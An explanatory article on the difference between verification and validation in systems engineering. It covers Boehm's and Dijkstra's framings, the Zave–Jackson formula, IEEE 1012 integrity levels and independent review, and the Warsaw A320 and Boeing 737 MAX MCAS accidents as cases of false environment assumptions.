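# Verification versus validation in systems engineering

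## Two questions about a design, and the terms needed to ask them

Engineers verify and validate a product before they let people depend on it. Verification means showing that the product meets its specification, a written statement, in words or in logic, of what the product must do. Validation means showing that the product meets its users' needs in the conditions where they will use it. Systems engineering, the discipline of designing products made of many interacting parts, distinguishes the two because a product can pass one and fail the other. Formal standards such as IEEE 1012 use the same distinction.

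The distinction between verification and validation has become more pressing now that computers generate antennas, circuits and software, some of which work in ways no engineer can explain. Whether anyone should use such a design depends on what validation requires of the people who do it.

### Boehm's questions and Dijkstra's firewall

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American contractor TRW, gave the distinction its best-known wording. He wrote about it in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, and in a 1984 *IEEE Software* article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his two questions as "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

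A good answer to one question is no evidence about the other. According to teaching notes from Brigham Young University, a team can check each stage of its work against the previous stage, find everything in order, and still build the wrong product. In *Software Engineering - As It Is* (1979), a survey of the field, Boehm described an order-processing project whose programmers did, in his view, beautiful work. Their system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced, because the project had spent too little effort on deciding what the system as a whole was for. He also mentioned medical information systems that were so unacceptable to doctors that their owners scrapped them. Boehm argued that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has done only part of the job, and that the engineer is also responsible for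 the specification.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made nearly the same distinction but took a different lesson from it. He had given a talk attacking the way universities taught programming, and *Teaching Computing Science* explains that the editors of *Communications of the ACM* invited colleagues to criticise it in print. Dijkstra's closing statement, *In reply to comments* (1989), separates the "correctness problem" of how to design an engine that meets its specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one people would like to have. He wanted the specification to serve as a "logical firewall" between the two problems, with symbol manipulation used for correctness and psychology and experiment for pleasantness. If the firewall holds, those who judge whether the specification suits its users can leave the engine's internal design to others.

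### The Zave and Jackson formula

Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out how a need relates to what a machine can sense and control. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) starts from the observation that a need concerns the world and not the machine. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the turnstile's computer cannot sense that a person has entered. It can sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The connection between those signals and what the zoo wants depends entirely on facts about turnstiles and visitors that hold whatever the computer does.

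Call the need R, the specification S, and the facts about the surroundings E, for environment assumptions: what the specification takes for granted about the world and the users around the product. Jackson and Zave require that

E, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can deduce what stands on its right from what stands on its left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that the deduction must go through with no further knowledge of the environment. Whatever the argument relies on has to appear in E, where someone can look at it and doubt it. A second condition concerns the design, D:

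D satisfies S

If both conditions hold and E is true, then installing D brings about R.

The turnstile shows the deduction at work. R, in its main part, is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. Among the environment assumptions, a visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping also keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. S therefore requires the computer to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the pushes have caught up with the coins, and to keep it locked until another coin drops. Pushes then never exceed coins, and the result is

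entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

Another clause requires the barrier to unlock within 250 milliseconds of a payment, so that visitors who have paid can get through promptly. These clauses serve the purpose of a specification, which is to let a programmer write the software without having to think about zoos.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), from a course at the University of Waterloo, moves the turnstile to a city park, where E has to include a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under. It calls E, S ⊢ R the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula and gives students three possible reasons for a failed deduction: the need may be unreasonable, the system may do too little, or the assumptions about the environment may be too weak.

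Validation must check the assumptions as well as the deduction, because a deduction from false assumptions does not show that the system will meet its requirements. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a password lock for keeping unauthorised people out of a building. Its designers assume that people remember their passwords and keep them secret. The lock may work well in an office but fail completely in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. D, S and R are the same in both buildings, but D is false in the care home. A similar assumption, true nearly everywhere but false on a wet runway at Warsaw, contributed to an airliner accident there in 1993.

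Verification checks whether D satisfies S. Validation checks whether E is true, whether R follows from E and S, and whether R is what people want.

Easterbrook draws the boundary differently, counting the step from E and S to R as verification because, once all three are written precisely enough, the answer no longer depends on opinion and a computer could in principle check it. He reserves validation for judging whether the analysts have found the relevant requirements and facts about the world, which he regards as always subjective. The Waterloo name for the formula suggests that the step from E and S to R is validation instead. So do the definitions above, since a product can meet S exactly while S is too weak to secure R, and Boehm would call that the wrong product.

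Easterbrook's remark about computers implies that part of validation may be open to machine-checked proof, a mathematical proof that a small program, the proof checker, has confirmed step by step. Every such proof has a trusted base, meaning everything assumed correct without proof, such as the checker, the model of the hardware and the runtime software. But no proof can establish that E is true of an actual building or that R is what its occupants want. Jackson explains that E in particular is hard to treat formally because any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions, whereas engineers have built computers so that their manuals describe them reliably.

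### A hospital door

Take an automatic door at the entrance to a hospital. A sensor covers the floor in front of it, though not the doorway itself, and a motor opens and closes it. The hospital and the manufacturer have agreed on the following:

- R: anyone who starts through the doorway gets through before the door closes.
- E: the sensor detects everyone on the floor in front of the door, and anyone who steps from there into the doorway is clear of it within five seconds.
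- S: the door opens when the sensor detects someone, and starts to close only when five seconds have passed since the sensor last detected anyone.

A technician times the door over a hundred openings and it never starts to close early, so D satisfies S. Then a patient in a wheelchair catches the front wheels on the metal strip across the threshold and needs eight seconds to get through, and the door closes on the chair.

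The error is in E, which falsely assumes that everybody clears the doorway in five seconds. Whoever wrote that was thinking of people on foot. The need was right, since R covers anyone, including the patient. The deduction was also sound, because the door would close on nobody if everybody did clear the doorway in five seconds.

A fault in another part of the formula could have caused the same injury. If the manufacturer had known that some patients take eight seconds and still specified five, E would have been true, but R would not have followed from it. If the hospital had asked for a door that serves people on foot, every step would have held, but the need would have been wrong. If the motor had started to close the door after three seconds, the fault would have been in D. This is the only one of the four faults that verification can find, and the technician would have caught it with the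 stopwatch.

To repair the design, the manufacturer can either correct E and lengthen the delay in S, which would make the lobby draughty, or add a sensor in the doorway so that the door no longer depends on how fast people move. Easterbrook discusses the same option for lifts, where an extra sensor lets the machine detect something that its designers previously had to assume.

### Before the design and after it

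Engineers can catch the fault in the door at two points. Requirements validation is checking, before or during design, that the specification is correct and complete for the need. A ward nurse might read "five seconds" in the door's specification and object, or someone might time patients at the old entrance. Product validation is trying the finished product, or a realistic version of it, in actual or simulated use. Engineers would ask patients in wheelchairs to go through the new door before it opens to the public, with someone ready to press the stop button.

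Requirements validation is the cheaper of the two, and Boehm's 1984 article recommends it because software problems are easier to handle early in a project. Boehm's other reason is that once a poor system is in service, its users develop habits to work around its defects, and those habits are very hard to change. Hospital porters might learn to stand in front of the door's sensor while a patient goes through, and after a year nobody would report the door as faulty.

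Requirements validation is not enough, however, because the people who know the need do not know all of it in advance. Boehm cites IBM's experience with roughly a million instructions of software a year, where a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development. The product also changes the environment that E describes. Jackson defines E as the environment as it will be once the machine is running, so E is partly a forecast, and he names traffic patterns and human habits as things that people forecast badly. A wider, easier door, for example, may draw patients who used to wait for a porter. Only a trial of the product, or of something close to it, can test such a forecast.

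Confusion over terms makes both verification and validation harder. According to the abstract of *The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, engineers often confuse the requirement with the specification, and then cannot tell what they should be validating or against what. Computer modellers also use "verification" and "validation" differently, with verification meaning solving the equations correctly and validation meaning solving the right equations.

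### Five things a person might understand

People who ask whether somebody must "understand" a design before others rely on it can mean several things. In the case of the door, a person might understand:

- the need: who has to get through the entrance, and what would count as harm to them
- the environment: how patients, porters and trolleys move, and how the sensor responds to them
- the specification: what the rule about five seconds requires, and what it leaves open
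- the behaviour: what the door does when people approach, stop, turn back or fall
- the inner workings: how the circuit and the program inside the controller produce that behaviour.

A person can understand a device's behaviour well without understanding its inner workings. Black-box tests, such as the technician's hundred timings, give only this kind of knowledge because they look only at inputs and outputs. Here, "design comprehension" means a person's grasp of how the inner workings produce the behaviour. It is close to the "operational principle" of a device, the explanation of how it works, a term that *Engineering and Software Engineering*, by Jackson, takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a pendulum clock, the falling weight drives gears that turn an escapement wheel by one tooth at each swing. Someone who knows this can predict without a trial that the clock will fail on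 a ship at sea, because the pendulum has to hang from a steady support. An owner cannot predict this just from knowing that the clock has kept good time on the mantelpiece.

In the same paper, Jackson rejects Dijkstra's firewall. He points out that nobody could write a program to print the first thousand primes without knowing what a prime is, so the specification depends on knowledge it does not contain. He goes further for systems that act on the physical world. Because their software components affect one another through the world as well as inside the computer, he concludes that no intelligible formal specification can cleanly separate the world from the computer. He took a milder position in the 1990s, when his specification allowed people to reason about each side without the other.

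The argument about primes shows that a designer needs to know about the world, but it leaves open whether the person who validates needs to know about the design. The argument about physical systems is stronger here, because if S is bound to leave things out, then "D satisfies S" guarantees less than it seems to, and somebody has to look for what is missing.

The door example can support either side. A nurse, or one patient in a few minutes, could find the fault without knowing anything about the controller. But that fault was easy to find because it appeared the first time a slow patient came through. Suppose the controller also makes the door close at several times its usual speed whenever it receives a certain pattern of radio signals. This would be an unintended function, which is something a product does that no requirement calls for. S specifies when the door may start to close but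 not how fast it may move, so S does not forbid the function, and weeks of trials with patients might never produce the signal. An engineer could find the function in an afternoon by reading the controller's program, provided the program was human-readable.

Which of the five kinds of understanding does validation require? If understanding the need, the environment, the specification and the behaviour is enough, engineers may be entitled to check-only acceptance, which means using a design because it passed its checks, even though nobody understands how it works. If validation also requires design comprehension, engineers can't use a machine-generated design until a person has worked out how it functions, no matter how many tests and proofs support it.

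## IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification and validation

IEEE 1012 lists the checks a project must carry out, and the records it must keep, before it can claim to have done verification and validation properly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose committees of volunteers write technical standards, publishes it. Companies have to follow the standard only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

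### From software plans to whole systems

The practice is older than the standard. *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) traces it to the loss of a Mariner space probe. The guidance software for the probe's Atlas rocket computed steering commands from the wrong radar data because a programmer had misused a hyphen. The paper gives the year as 1961, but the launch took place in July 1962. The US Air Force then required an independent review of the guidance equations and software for every mission-critical launch.

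The first edition of IEEE 1012, in 1986, covered only the plans that software projects write for verification and validation. The 1998 edition covered the verification and validation work itself. The next big change came with IEEE (2012), which has separate clauses for systems, software and hardware. The 2016 edition, IEEE (2017), added hardware to the title and has 260 pages. The current edition, IEEE (2025), has 309 pages. IEEE approved it in November 2024, which is why it is officially called IEEE 1012-2024, and published it on 22 August 2025.

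The central test has hardly changed since 1998. According to IEEE's abstracts, engineers using any edition since then determine whether the products of each activity conform to that activity's requirements, and whether the result satisfies its intended use and user needs. The quotations below come from the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), which was still a software standard. Later editions may word individual tasks differently.

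### The definitions, and two complaints about them

The 2004 edition gives two definitions each for verification and validation, one taken from a 1990 glossary and one longer. In the older definition, verification determines whether the products of a development phase "satisfy the conditions imposed at the start of that phase". For example, engineers check the design against the requirements and the code against the design. In the longer definition, verification provides objective evidence that the software and its documents "conform to requirements", that they follow "standards, practices, and conventions", and that each activity is complete enough for the next to begin.

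The longer definition of validation also has three clauses:

- The software must satisfy the "system requirements allocated to software", meaning the share of the whole system's job that its designers gave to the software. This clause is close to verification, since it compares the software with a document.
- It must "solve the right problem". One of the examples is to "use the proper system assumptions", which corresponds to E in the Zave–Jackson formula.
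- It must "satisfy intended use and user needs", which corresponds to R.

The older definition of validation is much weaker. It has engineers determine whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is verification under another name.

Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), complained of this same shift. He collected definitions from textbooks and manuals and found that they conflict. One textbook defines validation as checking the system against the customer's original requirements, while another defines it as trying the system in the most realistic environment achievable. When he asked students for validation risks and early ways to reduce them, they mostly named technical risks of missing the specification, and their remedies were mostly extra tests against it. Few proposed visiting the site or showing a prototype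 to the people who would use the product. In appraisals of organisations, he heard "We don't do validation, the customer does". Armstrong gave no counts, so this is one teacher's impression, but IEEE's older definition suggests that the problem extends beyond his classroom.

Michael Ryan and Louis Wheatcraft made a different complaint in *On the Use of the Terms Verification and Validation* (2017). They argued that both words are ambiguous unless the speaker names the thing to be checked: the requirements, the design or the system. Wheatcraft explained the scheme in an article in Project Performance International's *PPI SyEN 53*, a newsletter for systems engineers:

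| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Do they follow the rules for writing good requirements? | Do they convey what the stakeholders need? |
| Design | Does it reflect the requirements and follow the organisation's design rules? | Would a system built to it serve its purpose in use? |
| System | Does the built system meet its requirements? | Does it serve its purpose where people use it? |

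INCOSE's *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram based on the paper, adds the question "Do we still have the right system?" for the years after delivery. Even with these labels, verification and validation are easy to confuse. Wheatcraft's article uses the question "Did we build the right thing?" for system verification in one paragraph and for system validation a little later.

### Four integrity levels

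How much checking a project must do depends on the harm an error could cause. IEEE 1012 sorts software into four integrity levels, with level 4 the most critical. In its main example scheme, level 4 is for software whose failure would have grave consequences, such as loss of life, that nothing else could mitigate, and level 1 is for software whose failure would have negligible consequences.

An annex offers a second scheme, which combines the consequence of an error with a likelihood:

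| Consequence of an error | Reasonable | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (such as loss of life) | 4 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Critical (such as permanent injury) | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Marginal (such as severe injury or illness) | 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
| Negligible (such as minor injury) | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The likelihood grade measures how likely it is that circumstances will arise in which an error would matter, and the highest grade is "reasonable". An error in the hospital door would matter when a slow patient is in the doorway, which happens every day. If the door could cause severe injury, its timing software would belong at level 3. Where a cell in the table lists two levels, the project chooses between them based on the application and the ways of reducing the risk.

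A component that can influence a more critical component takes that component's level. Any tool that inserts or translates code, such as a compiler or an automatic code generator, takes the level of that code. IEEE wrote this rule long before language models could program, but read literally, it would put a model that writes level 4 code at level 4. It is hard to see how anyone would carry out the level 4 tasks on the model, which has no design document to trace its parts to.

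Higher levels require more tasks. At level 1, the team responsible for verification and validation can rely on the developer's own integration and system tests, and the minimum tasks do not include evaluating the source code. At level 2, the team must evaluate the code and review the developer's tests of individual components and the customer's acceptance tests. From level 3, it must also design and run its own tests and analyse hazards and security at every stage from concept to maintenance. At level 4, it must also check the contract and analyse how the requirements are divided among hardware, software and users. The work also becomes more thorough at higher levels. For example, a hazard analysis at level 3 may consider only significant software failures, whereas one at level 4 might examine the failures of each module.

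### A lift at level 4

If the hospital also had a lift, and software alone controlled when the car could move, a mistake could kill someone, so the function would belong at level 4. Real lifts have interlocks, which would mitigate an error and might lower the level. IEEE does not divide the tasks between people and machines. In general, though, machines are well suited to comparing documents with each other, while people are needed to compare a document with the hospital.

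At the concept stage, the team must validate that the proposal meets users' needs and contains no false assumptions. The first draft requires that the car never move with its doors open. An experienced lift engineer would object to this. The car sinks slightly when porters roll in a heavy bed, and it has to creep back up with the doors open or the wheels will catch on the step. A language model that had read enough lift manuals might raise the same objection, but somebody at the hospital has to say how heavy the beds are and how high a step the porters can manage. The team also lists the hazards and estimates how severe and probable each one is. A machine could draft the list, but people would have to decide which risks to accept.

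At the requirements stage, the team traces every software requirement to a system requirement and back again. A program can find a missing link, but an engineer has to judge whether an existing link is correct, for instance whether the permitted creeping movement is slow enough to be safe.

Machines can do most of the checking of the design and code. A program could explore every state the controller can reach and confirm that the doors are never open at full speed. It could also flag code that traces to no requirement, though a person would probably have to decide whether the extra code was harmless.

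In the test stage, machines can run the tests and compare the results with the expected ones. People have to choose acceptance tests that resemble a working day, with real beds and porters in a hurry, and judge whether the manual is good enough. At installation, a program can confirm that the lift has the software version the team tested, but someone has to check that the floor heights entered for this building are right. Once the lift is in service, the team must evaluate new constraints, such as an order for heavier beds.

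### Independent verification and validation

The people who built the lift would be poor judges of it. IEEE's annex on independent verification and validation describes three kinds of independence, each guarding against a different failure.

Technical independence means the evaluators took no part in development. It guards against errors that developers overlook because they are too close to the solution. The evaluators should also use their own analysis tools, or test any they share with the developers, since a faulty tool could hide the same error from both groups.

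Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time. Nobody in the development group can hold back bad news or press the evaluators to soften it. Financial independence puts the evaluators' budget outside the developers' control, so a project that is running late cannot spend the testing money on finishing the product.

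Projects often have less than full independence. The annex describes five arrangements, from "classical", which has all three kinds of independence in full, to "embedded", in which evaluators work side by side with the developers under the developers' budget. Regulations generally require the classical form at level 4. An internal team already knows the system, but it may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error. The same objection would apply to using one AI model both to write a program and to evaluate it.

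### What the evaluators have to understand

No task in the 2004 edition explicitly requires anyone to understand how the design works. A team shows that it has done a task by producing a report and recording any anomalies. Tasks about user needs, the operating environment and acceptance call for knowledge of the intended use and evidence from analysis and tests.

Other tasks assume that somebody can read the design. The source code evaluation includes checking that the code's documentation is "legible, understandable, and unambiguous to the intended audience". One objective of the design stage is to demonstrate that "no unintended features are introduced", which black-box tests alone cannot do, as in the example of the door with the hidden response to radio signals. Most of these tasks are verification, even where IEEE's wording is "verify and validate", because they compare the design or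 the code with a document. IEEE is also flexible about method. A team may check the sequence of a design's states using "domain expertise, prototyping results, engineering principles, or other basis", and "other basis" could presumably include a machine-checked proof.

The annexes, which are advisory, come closest to requiring evaluators to understand the design. Independent evaluators should form their "own understanding of the problem and how the proposed system is solving the problem". An optional task called algorithm analysis is to "rederive any significant algorithms and equations from basic principles and theories", which nobody could do for a design whose principles are unknown. Wallace and Fujii wrote in 1989 that evaluators need a "comprehensive engineering understanding of the technical problems and the possible solutions". Fujii chaired the working group for the 2004 edition,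 with Wallace as vice-chair, so the drafters probably expected evaluators to understand what they were evaluating.

IEEE 1012 has an annex on reused software, which covers old programs whose requirements or source code are missing. It lists substitutes for the usual tasks in decreasing order of desirability. Black-box testing is in the first group, ahead of reconstructing the code from the finished program. According to the annex, such tests miss errors that do not show in the outputs, and a project that needs high confidence should combine several techniques. If the team still cannot do all the checking that the software's integrity level requires, the project may use the program as long as it recognises the risk and plans for it.

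That is very nearly check-only acceptance. But it is a weaker precedent for machine-generated designs than it looks, because a person wrote the old program and presumably knew how it worked. The annex relies on that knowledge when it suggests interviewing the original developers and reading their notebooks.

Ryan and Wheatcraft's labels help show where the disagreement lies. Requirements validation can happen before any design exists, so it cannot depend on understanding one. System validation can be done by trying the system out. Design validation is harder because the product does not exist yet, so evaluators have to predict from the design how it will behave in use. They need either a person who can follow the design or a simulation they have good reason to trust.

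## Two aircraft systems that worked as specified: Warsaw 1993 and the 737 MAX

Civil aviation has one set of guidelines for validating requirements and another for verifying software. Neither is law, but regulators accept both as ways to show that an aircraft meets the law, so airliner manufacturers generally follow them.

ARP4754B, which the standards body SAE International published in 2023, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong time. They grade the worst effect on a scale that runs up to "catastrophic", and the grade determines how rigorous the rest of the development must be. They also have to validate the requirements and the assumptions behind them. They must write the assumptions down, pass them on to the people whose work depends on them, and support them with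 evidence such as analysis, simulation, tests or experience with a similar system.

DO-178C, a software standard from the American aviation body RTCA, applies once the system engineers hand their requirements to programmers. The programmers turn these into software requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to code from, and write the code. Reviewers check each layer against the one above it. None of DO-178C's 71 objectives for the most critical software is to validate the system requirements.

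This arrangement is close to Dijkstra's firewall, but it makes an exception for derived requirements, which programmers add beyond what the system engineers asked for. Suppose the programmer of the hospital door decides to ignore any sensor signal shorter than a tenth of a second, because the sensor is noisy. The rule is sensible, but it might also make the door miss a child who runs past the edge of the sensor's field. DO-178C requires programmers to send such additions back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a programmer is in no position to judge them.

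### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C also requires programmers to trace every requirement down to code and all code back up to requirements. Tracing down shows that nothing is missing, and tracing up is meant to expose unintended functions. If the door's controller had a hidden response to radio signals, a reviewer tracing that code would find no requirement for it.

Testing offers another chance to catch code that no requirement covers. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. No requirement mentions radio signals, so no test sends one, and the code that responds to them never runs. The engineers then have to explain why. Either they wrote too few tests, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

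Tracing code to requirements does not catch every problem. Two pieces of code may each serve a requirement and still do something unexpected together. Code can also trace to a wrong requirement, which is close to what happened in both aircraft systems below.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

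An airliner has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring an aircraft down, so the A320's computers kept them locked until certain conditions held:

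- The ground spoilers unlocked if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers unlocked only if the shock absorbers on both legs had compressed.

The crew could not override either lock. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The commission gives the threshold as 72 knots in its narrative but as a fraction of a computed reference speed in its system description.

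Air traffic control had passed on warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. But by then the wind had shifted behind them, and the tower's wind readings were out of date. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

The right landing gear leg touched down 770 metres along the runway at a ground speed of 170 knots, and its shock absorber compressed. The left shock absorber compressed nine seconds later, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after that, and the reversers reached full power another three seconds later. The wheel brakes became effective about 13 seconds after the first touch, according to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a synopsis hosted by a research group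 at Bielefeld University. The runway had several millimetres of water on it and three of the four main tyres had worn treads, so the tyres rode on the water instead of gripping the surface, which is called aquaplaning. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an earth bank 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

The two legs together had to carry only 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that speed the wings were still supporting most of that weight. The spoilers would have put the weight on the wheels, but under the load condition they could not deploy until the wheels were carrying enough weight. Even a lightly loaded wheel should spin up enough to meet the wheel-speed condition on a runway, but it may not on standing water.

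At the aircraft's average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared, stopping from 170 knots takes roughly 1,820 metres. The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left when it first touched down, so it might just have stopped in time if the locks had opened at once. However, the spoilers and reversers would have taken two or three seconds to deploy, which would have used up the margin.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, because they could still have abandoned the landing. It said the design and an inadequate manual had also influenced the crew's actions, and it advised Airbus to consider an emergency override.

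### The false assumption at Warsaw

O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, states that the braking software had operated according to its specification.

More thorough verification would not have helped. For the most critical software, DO-178C now requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The spoiler rule has four conditions, one for each shock absorber and one for the wheels on each leg, and five well-chosen tests can cover it. One of the five roughly matches the situation at Warsaw, with the right shock absorber compressed, the left one not compressed, and the left wheels turning too slowly. The software passes this test by keeping the spoilers locked.

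Jackson's scheme, in which the need R has to follow from the specification S and the environment assumptions E, helps to locate the error. For the reversers, it might look like this:

- R: the crew can use reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight.
- E: the aircraft is on the runway exactly when both shock absorbers have compressed.
- S: the reversers unlock exactly when both shock absorbers have compressed.

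R follows from E and S, and the software satisfied S. But E includes two claims, and only the first was true throughout the landing at Warsaw. It says that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the ground, and the software relies on it to prevent reverse thrust in the air. The second claim, that an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed, was false for nine seconds. The designers had probably thought harder about the first claim because an error in it could cause a worse accident.

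Jackson gives a similar example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light was connected to the current in the valve's electromagnet and not to the valve itself. In both cases, engineers used a signal they could measure in place of a fact they wanted to know, and during the accident the signal did not match the fact.

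In *From Worlds to Machines*, the computer scientist van Lamsweerde divides environment assumptions into hypotheses about the physical world and expectations of people. The Warsaw assumption about shock absorbers is a hypothesis. The assumptions that failed on the 737 MAX were mostly expectations, and van Lamsweerde points out that meeting expectations may require action, such as writing procedures for people to follow.

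### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. In some conditions, the engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. To help counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

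The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed this function. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack rose above a threshold. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), later listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues (FAA, 2021).

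MCAS also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds in 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, later reviewed the flight control system at the FAA's request. The covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS as growing from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

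Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS mistakenly moved the stabiliser as far as the system could move it. It classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its models. The NTSB does not give a figure in seconds for "immediate".

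Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, and did so again after the 2016 change. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, so the pilots had to deal only with a moving trim wheel, a heavy control column and a sinking nose.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude shown on the captain's side no longer matched those on the other side. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but MCAS pushed the nose down again, and this happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had met the same fault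 in the same aircraft on its previous flight. That crew cut off the electric trim after several nose-down movements and reached their destination.

On 10 March 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew knew about the cut-out switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The electric trim seems to have been on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted once more. All 157 people on board died.

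None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions, so they do not show how much better a crew could have done. But a design that relies on an immediate response needs evidence that ordinary crews will respond immediately, and the previous crew's survival is not evidence of that.

### Validation, verification and disclosure

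Most of the faults investigators found in MCAS were in requirements validation. The simulator tests left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so they could not show how pilots would respond to those alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they still applied, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions as the design changed. Boeing had committed to meeting the objectives of ARP4754A, the previous edition of the guidelines, which already covered the validation of assumptions.

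These faults affected the design. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", so its engineers verified the system against weaker requirements than those for a catastrophic hazard. Engineers are not supposed to let any single failure cause a catastrophe, so if Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, it would have had to justify relying on one sensor.

In *Problem Analysis and Structure*, Jackson suggests how to handle assumptions of this kind. He accepts that pilots almost always behave correctly, and he would let designers rely on this in one part of their analysis, provided they deal separately with what happens when pilots do not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review goes further by recommending a fail-safe principle, under which designers remove hazards through the design itself where they can and rely on pilots as little as possible.

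The 737 MAX also had at least one verification fault. It was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing said in May 2019 that the display software did not meet this requirement, because the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. A test against the requirement should have caught this. A working warning might have helped a crew understand what was happening, but MCAS would still have acted on the faulty reading. The review team also found the certification documents so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

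Disclosure is a separate matter. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of the function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's staff, and it knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the findings by saying that Boeing withheld key information. The review team's summary is more cautious, and its chairman's letter only raises the question of whether poor communication was partly responsible.

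Disclosure matters to validation because the people best able to question an assumption are often outside the design team. The review team noted that test pilots may not know enough about everyday operations, and that the pilots who evaluate operations may not know enough about certification. An airline pilot instructor might well have doubted that pilots would respond immediately to a function they had never heard of.

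### Would a better-informed reader have seen it?

Engineers could explain how both systems worked. The A320's spoiler rule fits in a sentence, and the NTSB described MCAS in a paragraph. Yet the false assumption in each system was hard to find, which suggests that understanding a design is not enough to expose its false assumptions.

Jackson's pendulum clocks are an older case. Clockmakers knew how the clocks worked, but early ones ran fast in winter and slow in summer, and the makers had to redesign the pendulum after noticing this. An explanation of how something works relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and a person can follow every step without noticing those assumptions.

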